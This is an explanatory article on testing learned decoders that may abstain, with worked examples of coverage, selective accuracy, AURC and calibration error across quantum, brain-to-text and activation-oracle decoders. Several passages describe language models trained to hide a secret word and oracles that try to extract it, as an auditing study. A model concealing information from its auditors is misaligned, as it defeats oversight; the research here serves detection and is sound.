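# Selective prediction with abstention: how learned decoders are tested before release

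## What learned decoders are and why some may abstain

A learned decoder is a machine-learning model that translates a signal people cannot read directly into a usable output, such as a label, a bit, a word or a longer text. The input might be error signals from a quantum processor, voltages from electrodes in a brain, or the numbers a language model computes while producing a reply. Engineers train the decoder on examples with known answers instead of writing the translation rules by hand.

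Some of these decoders may abstain, meaning they return no answer when a mistake looks too likely. This is called selective prediction. It complicates testing because a decoder can reach almost any accuracy by answering only the easiest inputs. Anyone deciding whether to release one therefore has to check how often it answers as well as how often its answers are right.

### Three kinds of decoder

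Quantum processors make errors constantly, so quantum error correction spreads one logical qubit, the unit a computation works with, over many physical qubits and repeatedly runs parity checks on neighbouring ones. The decoder takes the record of those checks, called the error syndrome, and estimates the probability that the logical qubit has flipped. *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) introduced a current example, Google's neural network AlphaQubit 2. The team knows the correct answers mostly because a simulator produces them along with the errors and the checks. On simulated grids of 23 by 23 data qubits, the network made about seven logical errors per hundred billion cycles. The team also tested it on recorded runs of Google's Willow chip, in which experimenters prepare the logical qubit in a known state and measure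 it at the end to see whether it flipped.

A brain-to-text decoder turns neural activity into written words. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one that a man paralysed by ALS, a degenerative nerve disease, used at home for more than 3,800 hours. As he tries to speak, 256 electrodes record from his speech motor cortex. Every 80 milliseconds a neural network converts the recording into probabilities for the sounds of English, and a language model assembles the most likely sequence of words. In research sessions, he tried to say sentences shown on a screen, and the decoder's output was compared with them. It got more than 99% of words right when he vocalised and 96.5% when he only mouthed them. At home there were no set sentences to compare against, so he rated the output himself, and 53.3% of 183,060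 sentences were completely correct straight away. Part of the gap arises because the research figures count correct words, while the home figure counts correct sentences. His sentences averaged about eleven words, and at 96.5% per word only about two in three would be completely correct if errors were independent. But Card and colleagues also concede that accuracy in free conversation was not consistently as high as with prompts.

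What counts as correct varies too. A brain decoder's text may be a word-for-word transcription, a choice from a list of candidates, or a paraphrase. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) insist in their survey, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, that each needs its own test.

The third kind of decoder works on language models. A model's activations are the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes text. An activation oracle is a second language model that receives those numbers along with a question in plain English and writes an answer. No reference lists what activations mean, so *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested the oracle on models with planted secrets. In one test, twenty models had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier tool that also uses the model's internals.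 The correct answers were known only because the secrets were planted, and an auditor examining an ordinary model has no such answers to check against.

### Why a wrong decoding is hard to notice

The user of a decoder can't check its output against the input the way anyone can look at a picture and see that an image classifier has labeled a cat as a dog, because a person who could read the signal would not need the decoder. The output alone doesn't reveal the error either, since a wrong bit from a quantum decoder looks exactly like a right one.

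Errors are harder to spot when the output is text, because a language model produces it, and language models write likely sentences even when the evidence is poor. The home transcripts that Card and colleagues print include "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" and "we were to understand or figure out in that moment". A stranger would probably guess that the first was the bad decoding, but the man using the decoder rated it mostly correct and the second incorrect. He could tell because he knew what he had meant to say, which his listener did not.

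When a decoder misreads an activation, there is no speaker to correct it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a newer decoder of this kind, built from two models. One writes an explanation of an activation, the other tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone, and training rewards a close match. Anthropic reports that the explanations sometimes invent details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that the original text did not contain. Invented claims about the model's internal reasoning are much harder to catch than errors like this one, which a reader can check against the text.

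The rebuilding test does not settle whether an explanation is true either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the test measures whether a sentence carries enough information to pick out the activation, which a sentence can do while describing the activation wrongly. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that under the standard training recipe, explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also picked up more unsupported details, so usefulness is weak evidence of truth. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) also reports incomplete or hallucinated descriptions from existing methods, among which it includes activation oracles.

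Asking the decoder how sure it is does not help. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) show two answers from one oracle about a model hiding the word "blue". One was right and one was wrong, but the oracle reported 100% confidence in both. Across the four oracles they tested, the confidence numbers that the oracles wrote carried no useful signal.

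### Predictor, confidence score and threshold

A system that can abstain has three parts, defined formally in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025). The predictor produces an answer for every input. A second function gives that answer a confidence score. The third part is a fixed threshold. If the score reaches it, the system releases the answer, and otherwise it returns nothing.

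The score can come from something other than the predictor's self-report. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle the secret-word question ten times with random sampling, and kept an answer only when at least eight of the ten samples agreed. Here the oracle is the predictor, the share of agreeing samples is the score, and 0.8 is the threshold. The filter raised accuracy from 46.6% on all items to 94.3% on the 19.4% of items that the oracle still answered.

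Per thousand items, that means 194 answers, of which about 11 are wrong. The filter also removes about 280 correct answers from the oracle. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens after an abstention. In quantum error correction, abstaining means discarding the whole run, called post-selection, and starting another. A person using a brain-to-text system can try the sentence again. An auditor who gets no answer from an oracle has to use another tool.

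Agreement among samples doesn't reveal consistent errors, since an oracle that makes the same mistake ten times gets a perfect score. It is still far better than self-report. For the two "blue" answers above, Torrielli and colleagues found that agreement over twenty samples was 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one, so any threshold between those numbers would have released the first and withheld the second.

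Lowering the threshold releases more answers and usually more mistakes, so the designer has to choose where to set it. One common aim, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states precisely, is to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping the error among the released answers under a chosen limit.

### Where the reject option comes from

The idea of abstaining is older than practical neural networks. Chow (1957) was working at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read printed characters, some of which were ambiguous because the print was worn or smudged. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* treats the problem as one of statistical decision theory. It assigns a weight to each possible consequence of the machine's decision, then minimises the expected loss. It also considers a second criterion, the lowest error rate for a given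 rejection rate.

Chow returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gives an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits this later paper with the cost-based version of the reject option. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of *c*. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, releasing it carries an average penalty of 1 − *p*, so the system should abstain whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *c*, which means whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 90%. The rule works only if *p* is a real probability, and a learned decoder's score may not be one.

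El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" and focused on the trade-off between risk (the error rate among released answers) and coverage (the share of inputs that get an answer). For this trade-off, the score only has to rank likely successes above likely failures. Their analysis assumes noise-free data, which in principle allows a learner to reach zero error on every input it answers. Real decoders do not meet this assumption, because two different error patterns in a quantum processor can leave the same syndrome, and then even the best possible decoder will sometimes be wrong.

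Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied selective prediction to modern neural networks. Their procedure takes a trained network and a tolerable error rate chosen by the user, then rejects as many inputs as needed to meet that rate with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it guaranteed an error of 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. Testing a decoder before release works in much the same way, with someone setting a tolerable error first and then using data to check whether the system meets it.

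### The vocabulary, with a medical example

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, gives the example of a diagnostic model that passes unclear tumour scans to a radiologist. Suppose such a model receives 1,000 scans, answers 800 and gets 760 of those right. Its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, is 80%. Its selective accuracy, the share of answered inputs it gets right, is 95%. The 200 scans passed to the radiologist lower the model's coverage but are not counted in its selective accuracy.

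Calibration is the match between stated confidence and observed accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. A model can rank its answers correctly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, it might assign 99% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time and 95% confidence to answers that are right only half the time.

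An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a kind of input that was absent from the data used to train and tune the model. For the tumour model, it could be a scan of a different organ or a blank image from a faulty scanner. The model should abstain on a blank image, but not on every unfamiliar input. Senior and colleagues trained AlphaQubit 2 on experiments of at most 168 cycles and then ran it on experiments of up to a million, where its error rate per cycle stayed stable apart from a small loss at the two largest code sizes tested. Abstaining on all the longer experiments would have been a waste. Release therefore depends on how the decoder treats OOD inputs that should get no answer.

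### Three sets of data

Testing an abstaining decoder takes three separate sets of labelled data. Developers use the first to train the decoder and the second to tune its threshold. They don't use the third until the final test.

The middle set exists because a good predictor can perform badly if its cut-off is in the wrong place. Bauer and colleagues noticed that some oracles lean towards "No" on yes-or-no questions. On one task an oracle scored 50%, no better than chance, even though its internal scores ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 83% of the time. Labelled examples would have shown where to put the cut-off.

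The last set is needed because tuning inflates accuracy on the inputs used for it. If a developer tries fifty thresholds on the same hundred inputs and keeps the best one, its result is partly luck, and its accuracy on those inputs will overstate its accuracy on new ones. Senior and colleagues divided their Willow data similarly, fine-tuning on one part, monitoring progress on another, and holding out a test set.

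How the data are split matters as much as the number of sets. Torrielli and colleagues had 6,000 samples for each oracle and method, but only twenty secret words, each combined with a hundred prompts and three questions. Shuffling the samples randomly would put every word in all three sets, so the final test would show little about performance on words not used for tuning. Torrielli and colleagues count their tuning data in words, and five were enough to tune the agreement score. Brain recordings pose a similar problem because signals drift from day to day, and two sentences recorded on the same afternoon have more in common than two recorded in different months.

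The release decision then depends on four measures. Selective accuracy at a target coverage is how often the decoder is right when it has to answer a set share of its inputs. Expected calibration error is an average gap between confidence and accuracy, which indicates whether users can trust the decoder's stated confidence. The out-of-distribution (OOD) false-positive rate is how often the decoder answers unfamiliar inputs when it should abstain. Inter-decoder agreement is how often a second, separately built decoder reads the same signal the same way.

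## Selective accuracy at a target coverage

An abstaining decoder's accuracy and coverage both depend on its threshold, so a release test fixes one in advance and measures the other.

### From a threshold to a curve

Both numbers come from counting. Take *N* test inputs with known answers and a threshold *τ*. Then:

- Coverage: *φ* = (inputs with a score of at least *τ*) ÷ *N*
- Selective accuracy: *A* = (correct answers with a score of at least *τ*) ÷ (inputs with a score of at least *τ*)
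- Selective risk: *R* = 1 − *A*

In a hypothetical example, developers run a decoder on 1,000 test inputs, and the decoder gives each answer one of four confidence scores.

| Confidence score | Inputs | Right answers | Accuracy in this row | Coverage with the threshold here | Selective accuracy with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 384 | 96% | 40% | 96% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 246 | 82% | 70% | 90% |
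| 0.65 | 200 | 110 | 55% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.45 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 100% | 77% |

With the threshold at 0.95, the decoder releases 400 answers, of which 384 (96%) are right. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 adds 300 answers, of which 246 (82%) are right, bringing the total to 630 right out of 700 (90%). At the lowest threshold, the decoder never abstains, and its accuracy over all inputs is 77%.

The four rows are four points on the accuracy–coverage curve, which plots selective accuracy against coverage. The curve slopes down because each row of answers is less accurate than the one above. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at 77% and abstaining would not improve accuracy. Only the order of the scores affects the curve, so relabelling them 4, 3, 2 and 1 would leave every point where it is.

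### Fixing the coverage or fixing the accuracy

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) defines two ways to state a requirement. A developer can fix a minimum coverage and look for the highest accuracy, or fix a maximum error rate and look for the largest coverage. With a minimum coverage of 70%, the invented decoder reaches 90% accuracy. With a maximum error rate of 5%, it can answer only 40% of its inputs, and with a maximum of 3%, no threshold meets the requirement.

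Fixing the coverage prevents a decoder from meeting an accuracy requirement by abstaining on almost everything. It also makes decoders comparable. A decoder with 94% accuracy at 50% coverage may be better or worse than one with 91% at 70%, and finding out requires measuring both at the same coverage.

A brain-to-text system needs high coverage, because its user has to repeat every sentence it withholds. A limit on the error rate is a more natural requirement for a laboratory that can discard many attempts at preparing a quantum state, as long as the laboratory also sets a minimum coverage.

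### Why coverage moves on new data

To aim for 70% coverage, a developer sets the threshold at the 30th percentile of the confidence scores on the tuning set, so that 70% of the scores lie above it. The share above that threshold will be different on new inputs, partly by chance. With 1,000 inputs in each set, chance typically shifts coverage by about two percentage points.

A change in the signal can move coverage much further. Suppose the invented decoder's input gets noisier after tuning, and the next 1,000 inputs fall into the four rows as 300, 250, 250 and 200, with the same accuracy within each row as before. At the old threshold of 0.85, the decoder now answers 55% of inputs instead of 70%. Users get an abstention almost half the time, but anyone monitoring only accuracy would miss the problem because selective accuracy is still just under 90%. The developers could restore 70% coverage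 by releasing 150 of the answers with a score of 0.65, but accuracy would then fall to about 82%.

This example favors the decoder because accuracy within each row stays the same. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted pictures, and a cancer detector on scans from a hospital system absent from its training data. Abstaining helped less as the changes grew stronger, because the classifiers were confident about more of their mistakes. A final test therefore has to use the threshold set during tuning and report the coverage it produced alongside the accuracy.

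### Why coarse scores leave few thresholds

The invented decoder has four possible scores, so it has only four useful thresholds, and none of them gives 80% coverage. The developers could accept 70% coverage, or they could also release a random half of the answers scored 0.65. The second option would give 80% coverage at about 86% accuracy, but chance would decide which of the inputs scored 0.65 got an answer.

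Language models that write their confidence as a number have the same problem, since they tend to reuse a few values. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model in several ways on mathematics and programming problems, then counted the usable thresholds for each version. Their own method, CREDO, sets aside two special tokens and uses the probability of one relative to the other as the confidence score. It gave 372 usable thresholds in mathematics and 932 in programming. The versions trained with other methods wrote their confidence as text and had between 10 and 22. In programming, the version trained with one of these methods, DCPO, gave its highest score to half the problems, so no threshold could make it answer fewer.

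Fan and colleagues recovered some of the missing detail from the models themselves. They averaged over the digits a model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the one number it wrote. This gave a continuous score without retraining, and it ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the written number did in every case.

Agreement among samples is also a coarse measure. The ten-sample score that Bauer and colleagues used can take at most ten values, so a developer who needs a particular coverage may have to draw more samples per input, which takes more compute.

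### What separates a real curve from the ideal one

The invented decoder gets 770 of its 1,000 answers right. A perfect confidence score would rank those 770 above the 230 errors, so selective accuracy would stay at 100% up to 77% coverage, then fall because every additional answer released would be wrong. Rabanser and Papernot use this as the ideal curve. For a decoder with overall accuracy *a*, the ideal selective accuracy is 1 up to a coverage of *a*, and *a* ÷ *φ* at any higher coverage *φ*.

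At 70% coverage, the hypothetical decoder's accuracy is ten points below what a perfect ranking would achieve. At 90% coverage, a perfect ranking would achieve only 85.6%, and the decoder is about three points below that. At full coverage, the gap is zero because the decoder answers every input, so the ranking doesn't affect accuracy.

Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms. The first is noise that no model can remove, such as the ambiguity of a quantum syndrome with more than one possible cause. The second is error from using a model too simple for the task. The third is ranking error, which arises when the scores put some wrong answers above right ones. The fourth is statistical error from using a finite sample, and the fifth covers practical faults such as incomplete training or a shift in the data.

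In their experiments, larger networks came closer to the ideal curve, and the curves were lower for pictures whose labels human annotators disagreed about. Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant so that its confidence scores better match its accuracy. It improved the match but hardly changed the gap to the ideal curve, because it leaves the scores in almost the same order. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most.

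Rabanser and Papernot also suggest training a second model to predict which of the first model's answers are wrong, to find out whether a ranking can improve. If the second model predicts errors better than the first model's own confidence scores do, those scores are missing information that the data could supply. This test is useful because the size of the gap alone doesn't reveal its cause. They concede that the five terms don't divide the gap neatly either, since a larger network can improve both the answers and their ranking.

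In an earlier comparison, Pugnana and colleagues found no clear winner among 18 methods of selective classification, including ensembles of networks, on 44 datasets of images and tables. Most methods did not differ significantly. Averaging several networks is therefore reasonable to try, but a developer still has to measure the curve on the decoder in question. Neither set of experiments included quantum or brain decoders.

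### Discarding runs in quantum decoding

For quantum decoding, theory supplies a best ranking. In *Machine Learning Optimal Quantum Error Correction Thresholds*, Seip, Colmenarez and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate from a syndrome the probability that the logical qubit is intact and the probability of each of three kinds of logical error. The decoder acts on the most probable of these four outcomes. To post-select, it discards the run unless that outcome's probability exceeds a cut-off.

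Seip and colleagues prove that no other rule can achieve a lower error rate than this one among the runs it keeps, unless it discards a larger share of runs. This is because the success rate among kept runs is the average of their highest probabilities. Swapping a kept run for a discarded one replaces a higher probability with a lower one, and keeping extra runs adds only probabilities below the cut-off.

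The proof requires the true probabilities, which a trained network can only estimate. If the network ranks two syndromes in the wrong order, a better rule may exist. This is Rabanser and Papernot's ranking error in a setting where the correct order is exactly defined.

Seip and colleagues show that post-selection need not discard nearly all runs on larger quantum computers, which is a common objection to it. Below a critical level of physical noise, the correct decoding becomes more certain as the code grows, so a fixed cut-off discards a shrinking share of runs. In their simulations, the critical level was the same with and without post-selection.

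*Error mitigation for logical circuits using decoder confidence* (Dincă, Chan and Benjamin, 2026) gives the clearest example of how much a few rejections can reduce errors. Its simulations used a conventional matching decoder, not a learned one, on grids of up to 19 by 19 data qubits. The confidence score measures how close the clusters of suspected errors come to forming a chain across the grid, which would flip the logical qubit. On a 13 by 13 grid, discarding one run in ten million cut the logical error rate tenfold, and discarding one in a thousand cut it by five orders of magnitude.

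The evidence for the smaller figure is more direct than the evidence for the larger one. If removing one run in ten million eliminates nine-tenths of the errors, at most about one run in nine million failed to begin with, or roughly a hundred of the billion runs simulated. A rate 100,000 times lower would not show up in a billion runs, so the larger figure must rest on the error probabilities that Dincă and colleagues calculate from the confidence scores with a fitted curve.

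How much abstaining helps depends on how concentrated a decoder's errors are at low scores. The invented decoder has to abstain on 30% of inputs to cut its error rate from 23% to 10%, because its errors are spread over all four rows. The simulated quantum decoder's errors are concentrated in a tiny number of runs with very low scores.

Small rejection rates add up over a long computation because it has many decoding windows, which are batches of checks that the decoder processes together. If a computation has a million windows and the decoder rejects one window in ten million, about 90% of computations finish without a rejection. If it rejects one in a thousand, practically none do. Strict rejection therefore suits short tasks that can restart with little lost work, such as preparing a special state for later use.

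Dincă and colleagues estimate that, for one long physics calculation, a milder rule would let a 19 by 19 grid match the error rate of a 21 by 21 grid but would increase running time by 64%. They extrapolated this from simulations of an 11 by 11 grid and treated the windows as independent, although real windows are not.

### One number for the whole curve

Developers comparing many candidates often want one number for the whole curve. The usual choice is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, sort the answers from most to least confident and find the error rate of the top one, the top two, and so on down to all *N*. AURC is the average of these error rates:

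The area under the risk-coverage curve is AURC = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) ÷ *n*, where *n* is the total number of answers and *R*ᵢ is the error rate among the *i* most confident answers.

Lower scores are better. The invented decoder scores about 0.088 if ties are in random order. It would score 0.029 with a perfect ranking and 0.23 with a completely random one.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises risk across all coverage levels, so developers can use it without first choosing a threshold. This helps because they may not know how bad an abstention will be for each future user. As a single number, AURC can also serve as a training target. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, rewarded language models according to a modified AURC. They modified it because the original penalises errors but gives no credit for correct answers.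 Their models balanced risk and coverage better than models rewarded for accuracy or for calibrated confidence, on both familiar and new tasks.

One objection to AURC is that it mixes the quality of the answers with the quality of the ranking. A decoder that is right 92% of the time and assigns its confidence at random would have an AURC of 0.08, which is lower and therefore better than the invented decoder's. But at 40% coverage it would still be right 92% of the time, while the invented decoder would be right 96% of the time.

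Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, give a small example using a related measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, where higher is better. One classifier gets six of ten inputs right and another gets nine, but their areas are almost identical, at 0.863 and 0.865. Random confidence scores would give the first classifier about 0.64 and the second about 0.91, so the first classifier's scores are better than chance and the second's are worse.

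AURC also gives great weight to the most confident answers, because they count towards the error rate at every coverage. Among 1,000 answers, a mistake in first place adds about eleven times as much as a mistake in 500th place. This can produce a difference in AURC that users never notice. In the programming tests of Fan and colleagues, CREDO had an AURC of 16.8% and DCPO 21.3%, but their accuracies at 80% coverage were 68.6% and 67.9%, and they were just as close at 90%. Most of the gap in AURC must come from coverages below half, which do not matter to someone who needs 80%.

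Several alternatives address parts of this:

- Excess AURC subtracts the area under the ideal curve. For the invented decoder, this leaves 0.059.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The invented decoder's is 0.82, counting ties as half. It measures ranking alone, but Rabanser and Papernot point out that a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee a better accuracy–coverage curve.
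- AUGRC, a proposal from 2024, multiplies by coverage, so that it averages the share of *all* inputs that get a wrong answer. A mistake in first place then counts only about twice as much as one in 500th.

A different approach is to put a price on abstaining. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, start from the same costs as Chow, with 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for an abstention. The average cost per input is then:

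expected cost = *R* × *φ* + *c* × (1 − *φ*)

If the penalty for abstaining is 0.1, the hypothetical decoder has its lowest expected penalty, 0.076, at 40% coverage. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.3, the lowest expected penalty is 0.16, at 70% coverage. If it is 0.5, the lowest is 0.21, at 90% coverage.

When *c* is unknown, Estienne and colleagues average over its possible values, using an adjustable weighting that sets how heavily confident mistakes are penalised. Unlike AURC, which uses only the order of the scores, their measure also penalises scores that are not accurate probabilities.

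### When some errors cost more than others

Even this formula, as used here, weights every wrong answer equally. A brain-to-text decoder that garbles a remark about a film does less harm than one that turns "I can't breathe" into a harmless-sounding sentence, but AURC treats the two errors alike. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that two systems with right and wrong answers in the same positions always have the same AURC, however much their errors differ in severity, and that AURC can rank two systems in the wrong order.

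Suppose systems A and B each answer ten questions and make one mistake. A's mistake is sixth in its confidence ranking, and B's is first. A has a much better AURC, at 0.065 against 0.293 for B (lower is better). But suppose each right answer gains 1 point, A's mistake loses 10 and B's loses 1. B then scores higher on the measure that Lei and colleagues propose, which averages the total benefit over all coverages.

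A single threshold also works poorly when the penalty for an error varies between inputs. If an error on a particular input has penalty *L* and an unnecessary refusal has penalty *k*, Lei and colleagues show that the system should answer when its chance of being right is at least (*L* − *k*) ÷ (1 + *L*). With *k* at 2, their default, the required confidence is 86% when *L* is 20 and 97% when *L* is 100. A decoder with a single threshold will therefore answer some inputs it should refuse or refuse some it should answer.

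The experiments are less conclusive than the proofs. They tested 20 language models on 15,000 questions, with other language models judging how serious each mistake would be. Three of the models got 60% to 61% of the answerable questions right, but their scores for overall benefit ranged from 0.75 to 0.82. However, half of the questions called for a refusal, and the three models also differed in how often they refused those, so differences in the seriousness of their mistakes explain only part of the spread. The estimates of seriousness are also rough. On a sample of 1,500 questions, their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking by 25 people.

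The area under the accuracy-coverage curve is most useful before the release decision, when developers are choosing between candidates. The released decoder will run at one threshold, so its users will experience the accuracy and coverage at that threshold. If some errors are much worse than others, the test should count those separately or weight errors by severity.

### What an average can hide

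Selective accuracy is an average over all the answers released, so it can be high even when the decoder does badly on one group of inputs. At 70% coverage, the invented decoder gets 630 of 700 answers right, or 90%. Suppose 100 of the 700 answers come from recordings made late in the day, when the user is tired, and only 60 of those are right. The decoder then gets 570 of the other 600 right, so its accuracy is 95% for most of the day and 60% late in the day.

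Coverage can be just as uneven. A decoder that answers 70% of inputs overall might answer 80% of common words and 20% of names. In their benchmark, Pugnana and colleagues checked whether methods reject some classes more than others. Raising the threshold may not improve accuracy on a weak group, because the decoder may be confident in its wrong answers there.

Lei and colleagues compared two models by subject and found that GPT-5.6 Sol answered more questions than Gemini 3.6 Flash. This gave it an advantage in subjects where mistakes have minor consequences, but it lost more where the consequences are serious. A tester who expects differences like these can report coverage and selective accuracy for each important group, and set a minimum for the worst one. The tester has to choose the groups before the final test and have enough inputs for each, since 20 evening recordings would give a very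 imprecise estimate of accuracy in the evening.

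## Calibration error

Selective accuracy depends only on the order of the confidence scores, but people also act on the scores' numerical values. A person who sees 95% next to a decoded sentence may send it without rereading it, and would be misled if such sentences were right only 80% of the time.

### Computing the error

The usual measure of such a mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

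ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The invented decoder has only four confidence scores, so each can have its own bin. Its answers at 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.45 are right 96%, 82%, 55% and 30% of the time, which makes the gaps 0.01, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.15. Over all 1,000 inputs:

ECE = 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.048

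At 70% coverage the decoder releases only the 700 answers in the first two bins:

ECE = (400 ÷ 700) × 0.01 + (300 ÷ 700) × 0.03 = 0.019

### Which answers to count

If the release criterion is an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.03, this decoder passes when ECE is measured only on the answers it releases and fails when it is measured on all inputs. The criterion therefore has to specify which set to use. Users see only released answers, so the ECE on those answers describes their experience. The ECE on all inputs matters if someone may lower the threshold later, or if withheld answers go to a human reviewer with their scores attached.

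A limit on ECE can be less strict when it is applied to all inputs than when it is applied only to released answers. Suppose the gaps were 0.06 in the top two bins and zero in the others. ECE would be 0.042 over all inputs and 0.06 over the released answers, so a decoder would pass a limit of 0.05 on all inputs but exceed it on the released answers.

A third version of ECE includes abstentions and counts each one as a wrong answer, at whatever confidence the system gave it. Yang (2026) uses this version in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* to test a fact-checking system that can return "uncertain", which it did for 6 of 95 claims. The system's ECE over all 95 claims was 0.051, compared with 0.010 for a system that searched the web and always answered. Some of that difference may come from the counting rule, since six abstentions at 50% confidence, in a bin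 of their own, would add about 0.03. Under the same rule, the invented decoder's ECE at 70% coverage would be 0.188, because all 300 abstentions would count as errors.

### Abstaining to improve calibration

A decoder can also abstain to make its remaining confidence scores more trustworthy. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) calls a system selectively calibrated if, at any given confidence level, the share of released predictions that are correct equals that confidence. Its motivating example is lung cancer screening. If a patient has a 30% risk, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be correct, but the doctor still needs to know the risk. A system that abstains only on likely errors may release that prediction with a badly wrong risk estimate.

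In one toy example with two kinds of input, the model's confidence is exactly right on the first kind and too low by a fixed amount on the second. Abstaining on the second kind brings the selective calibration error to zero, even though the model was more accurate on those inputs than its confidence indicated.

In practice nobody knows in advance which inputs have misleading scores, so Fisch and colleagues train a small second network to find them. It uses the first model's confidence and several measures of how unusual the input is, and they train it on deliberately distorted data to help it handle unfamiliar conditions. They tested it on photographs corrupted in ways absent from training and on 1,337 lung scans from a new hospital. Calibration error, averaged over coverage levels, was 18% to 25% lower than with standard methods such as abstaining on low confidence. The lung results varied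 more because there was much less data.

This second network does not change the confidence scores. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) also applies a simple correction to the scores, which has to fit only the inputs the system keeps. In one test, on microscope images of cells from a new batch of experiments, correcting the scores without abstaining reduced ECE from 0.308 to 0.055. Also abstaining on the least confident answers raised it to 0.071, averaged over coverages from 50% to 100%, while the best trained selectors reached 0.036.

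The invented decoder's expected calibration error (ECE) falls when it drops its low-scoring answers, because those have the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy. The cell images show that dropping low scores doesn't always reduce ECE. If a model's most confident answers are its worst calibrated, keeping only those increases the average gap.

Better calibration can also reduce accuracy. Suppose two groups of answers both have 70% confidence, but one is right 99% of the time and the other 70%. A selector that optimizes only for calibration will reject the first group. On the cell images, the selectors with the lowest ECE averaged 22% accuracy, compared with 27% without abstention and 35% when low-confidence answers were withheld. Developers who set limits on both calibration error and accuracy therefore have to test them with the same abstention rule.

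### What a low ECE can hide

A decoder that assigns 77% confidence to every answer and is right 77% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Its scores are useless for deciding when to abstain, since they are all the same. A test that limits ECE therefore also needs a measure of how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, such as AUROC or selective accuracy at the target coverage.

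ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With five bins of equal width, the invented decoder's scores of 0.95 and 0.85 share a bin, where average confidence is 90.7% and accuracy is 90%. ECE over the released answers drops from 0.019 to 0.007, although no answer or score has changed, because the decoder is slightly underconfident at 0.95 and overconfident at 0.85, and the two errors largely cancel.

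Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel completely. For example, a bin might hold 50 answers at 81% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 50 at 89%, of which 40 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the calibration error, even though every score is off by nine points and the more confident answers are less accurate.

Narrower bins would expose that case, but not errors that cancel between groups with the same score. In the earlier example of a tired user, only 60 of the 100 answers from late in the day were right. All 100 had a confidence of at least 0.85, so the decoder was overconfident on them by 25 points or more, while its overall ECE was 0.019. Testers have to compute ECE separately for groups like this one.

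The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The invented decoder scores 0.135 over all inputs, and the version that gives every answer 77% confidence scores 0.177, so its useless confidence scores no longer look perfect. But only 0.005 of the 0.135 comes from miscalibration. The rest reflects how uncertain the answers are and would remain even with perfect calibration. A decoder with easier inputs could score 0.048 by being right 95% of the time and giving every answer 95% confidence. The Brier score is a good check on ECE when decoders are tested on the same inputs, but a poor substitute for a limit on calibration error.

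### Why small tests exaggerate the error

Even a perfectly calibrated decoder will almost never have a measured ECE of zero. If a bin holds 20 answers at 90% confidence and the true accuracy is 90%, the number of right answers will vary around 18, and the gap between confidence and measured accuracy will average about five points. With 2,000 answers, it would average about half a point. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling.

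Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model with confidence scores like those of a real image classifier. They drew a million test sets of 200 answers each and computed expected calibration error (ECE) with the usual 15 bins. The ECE was systematically large, although the model's true calibration error was zero.

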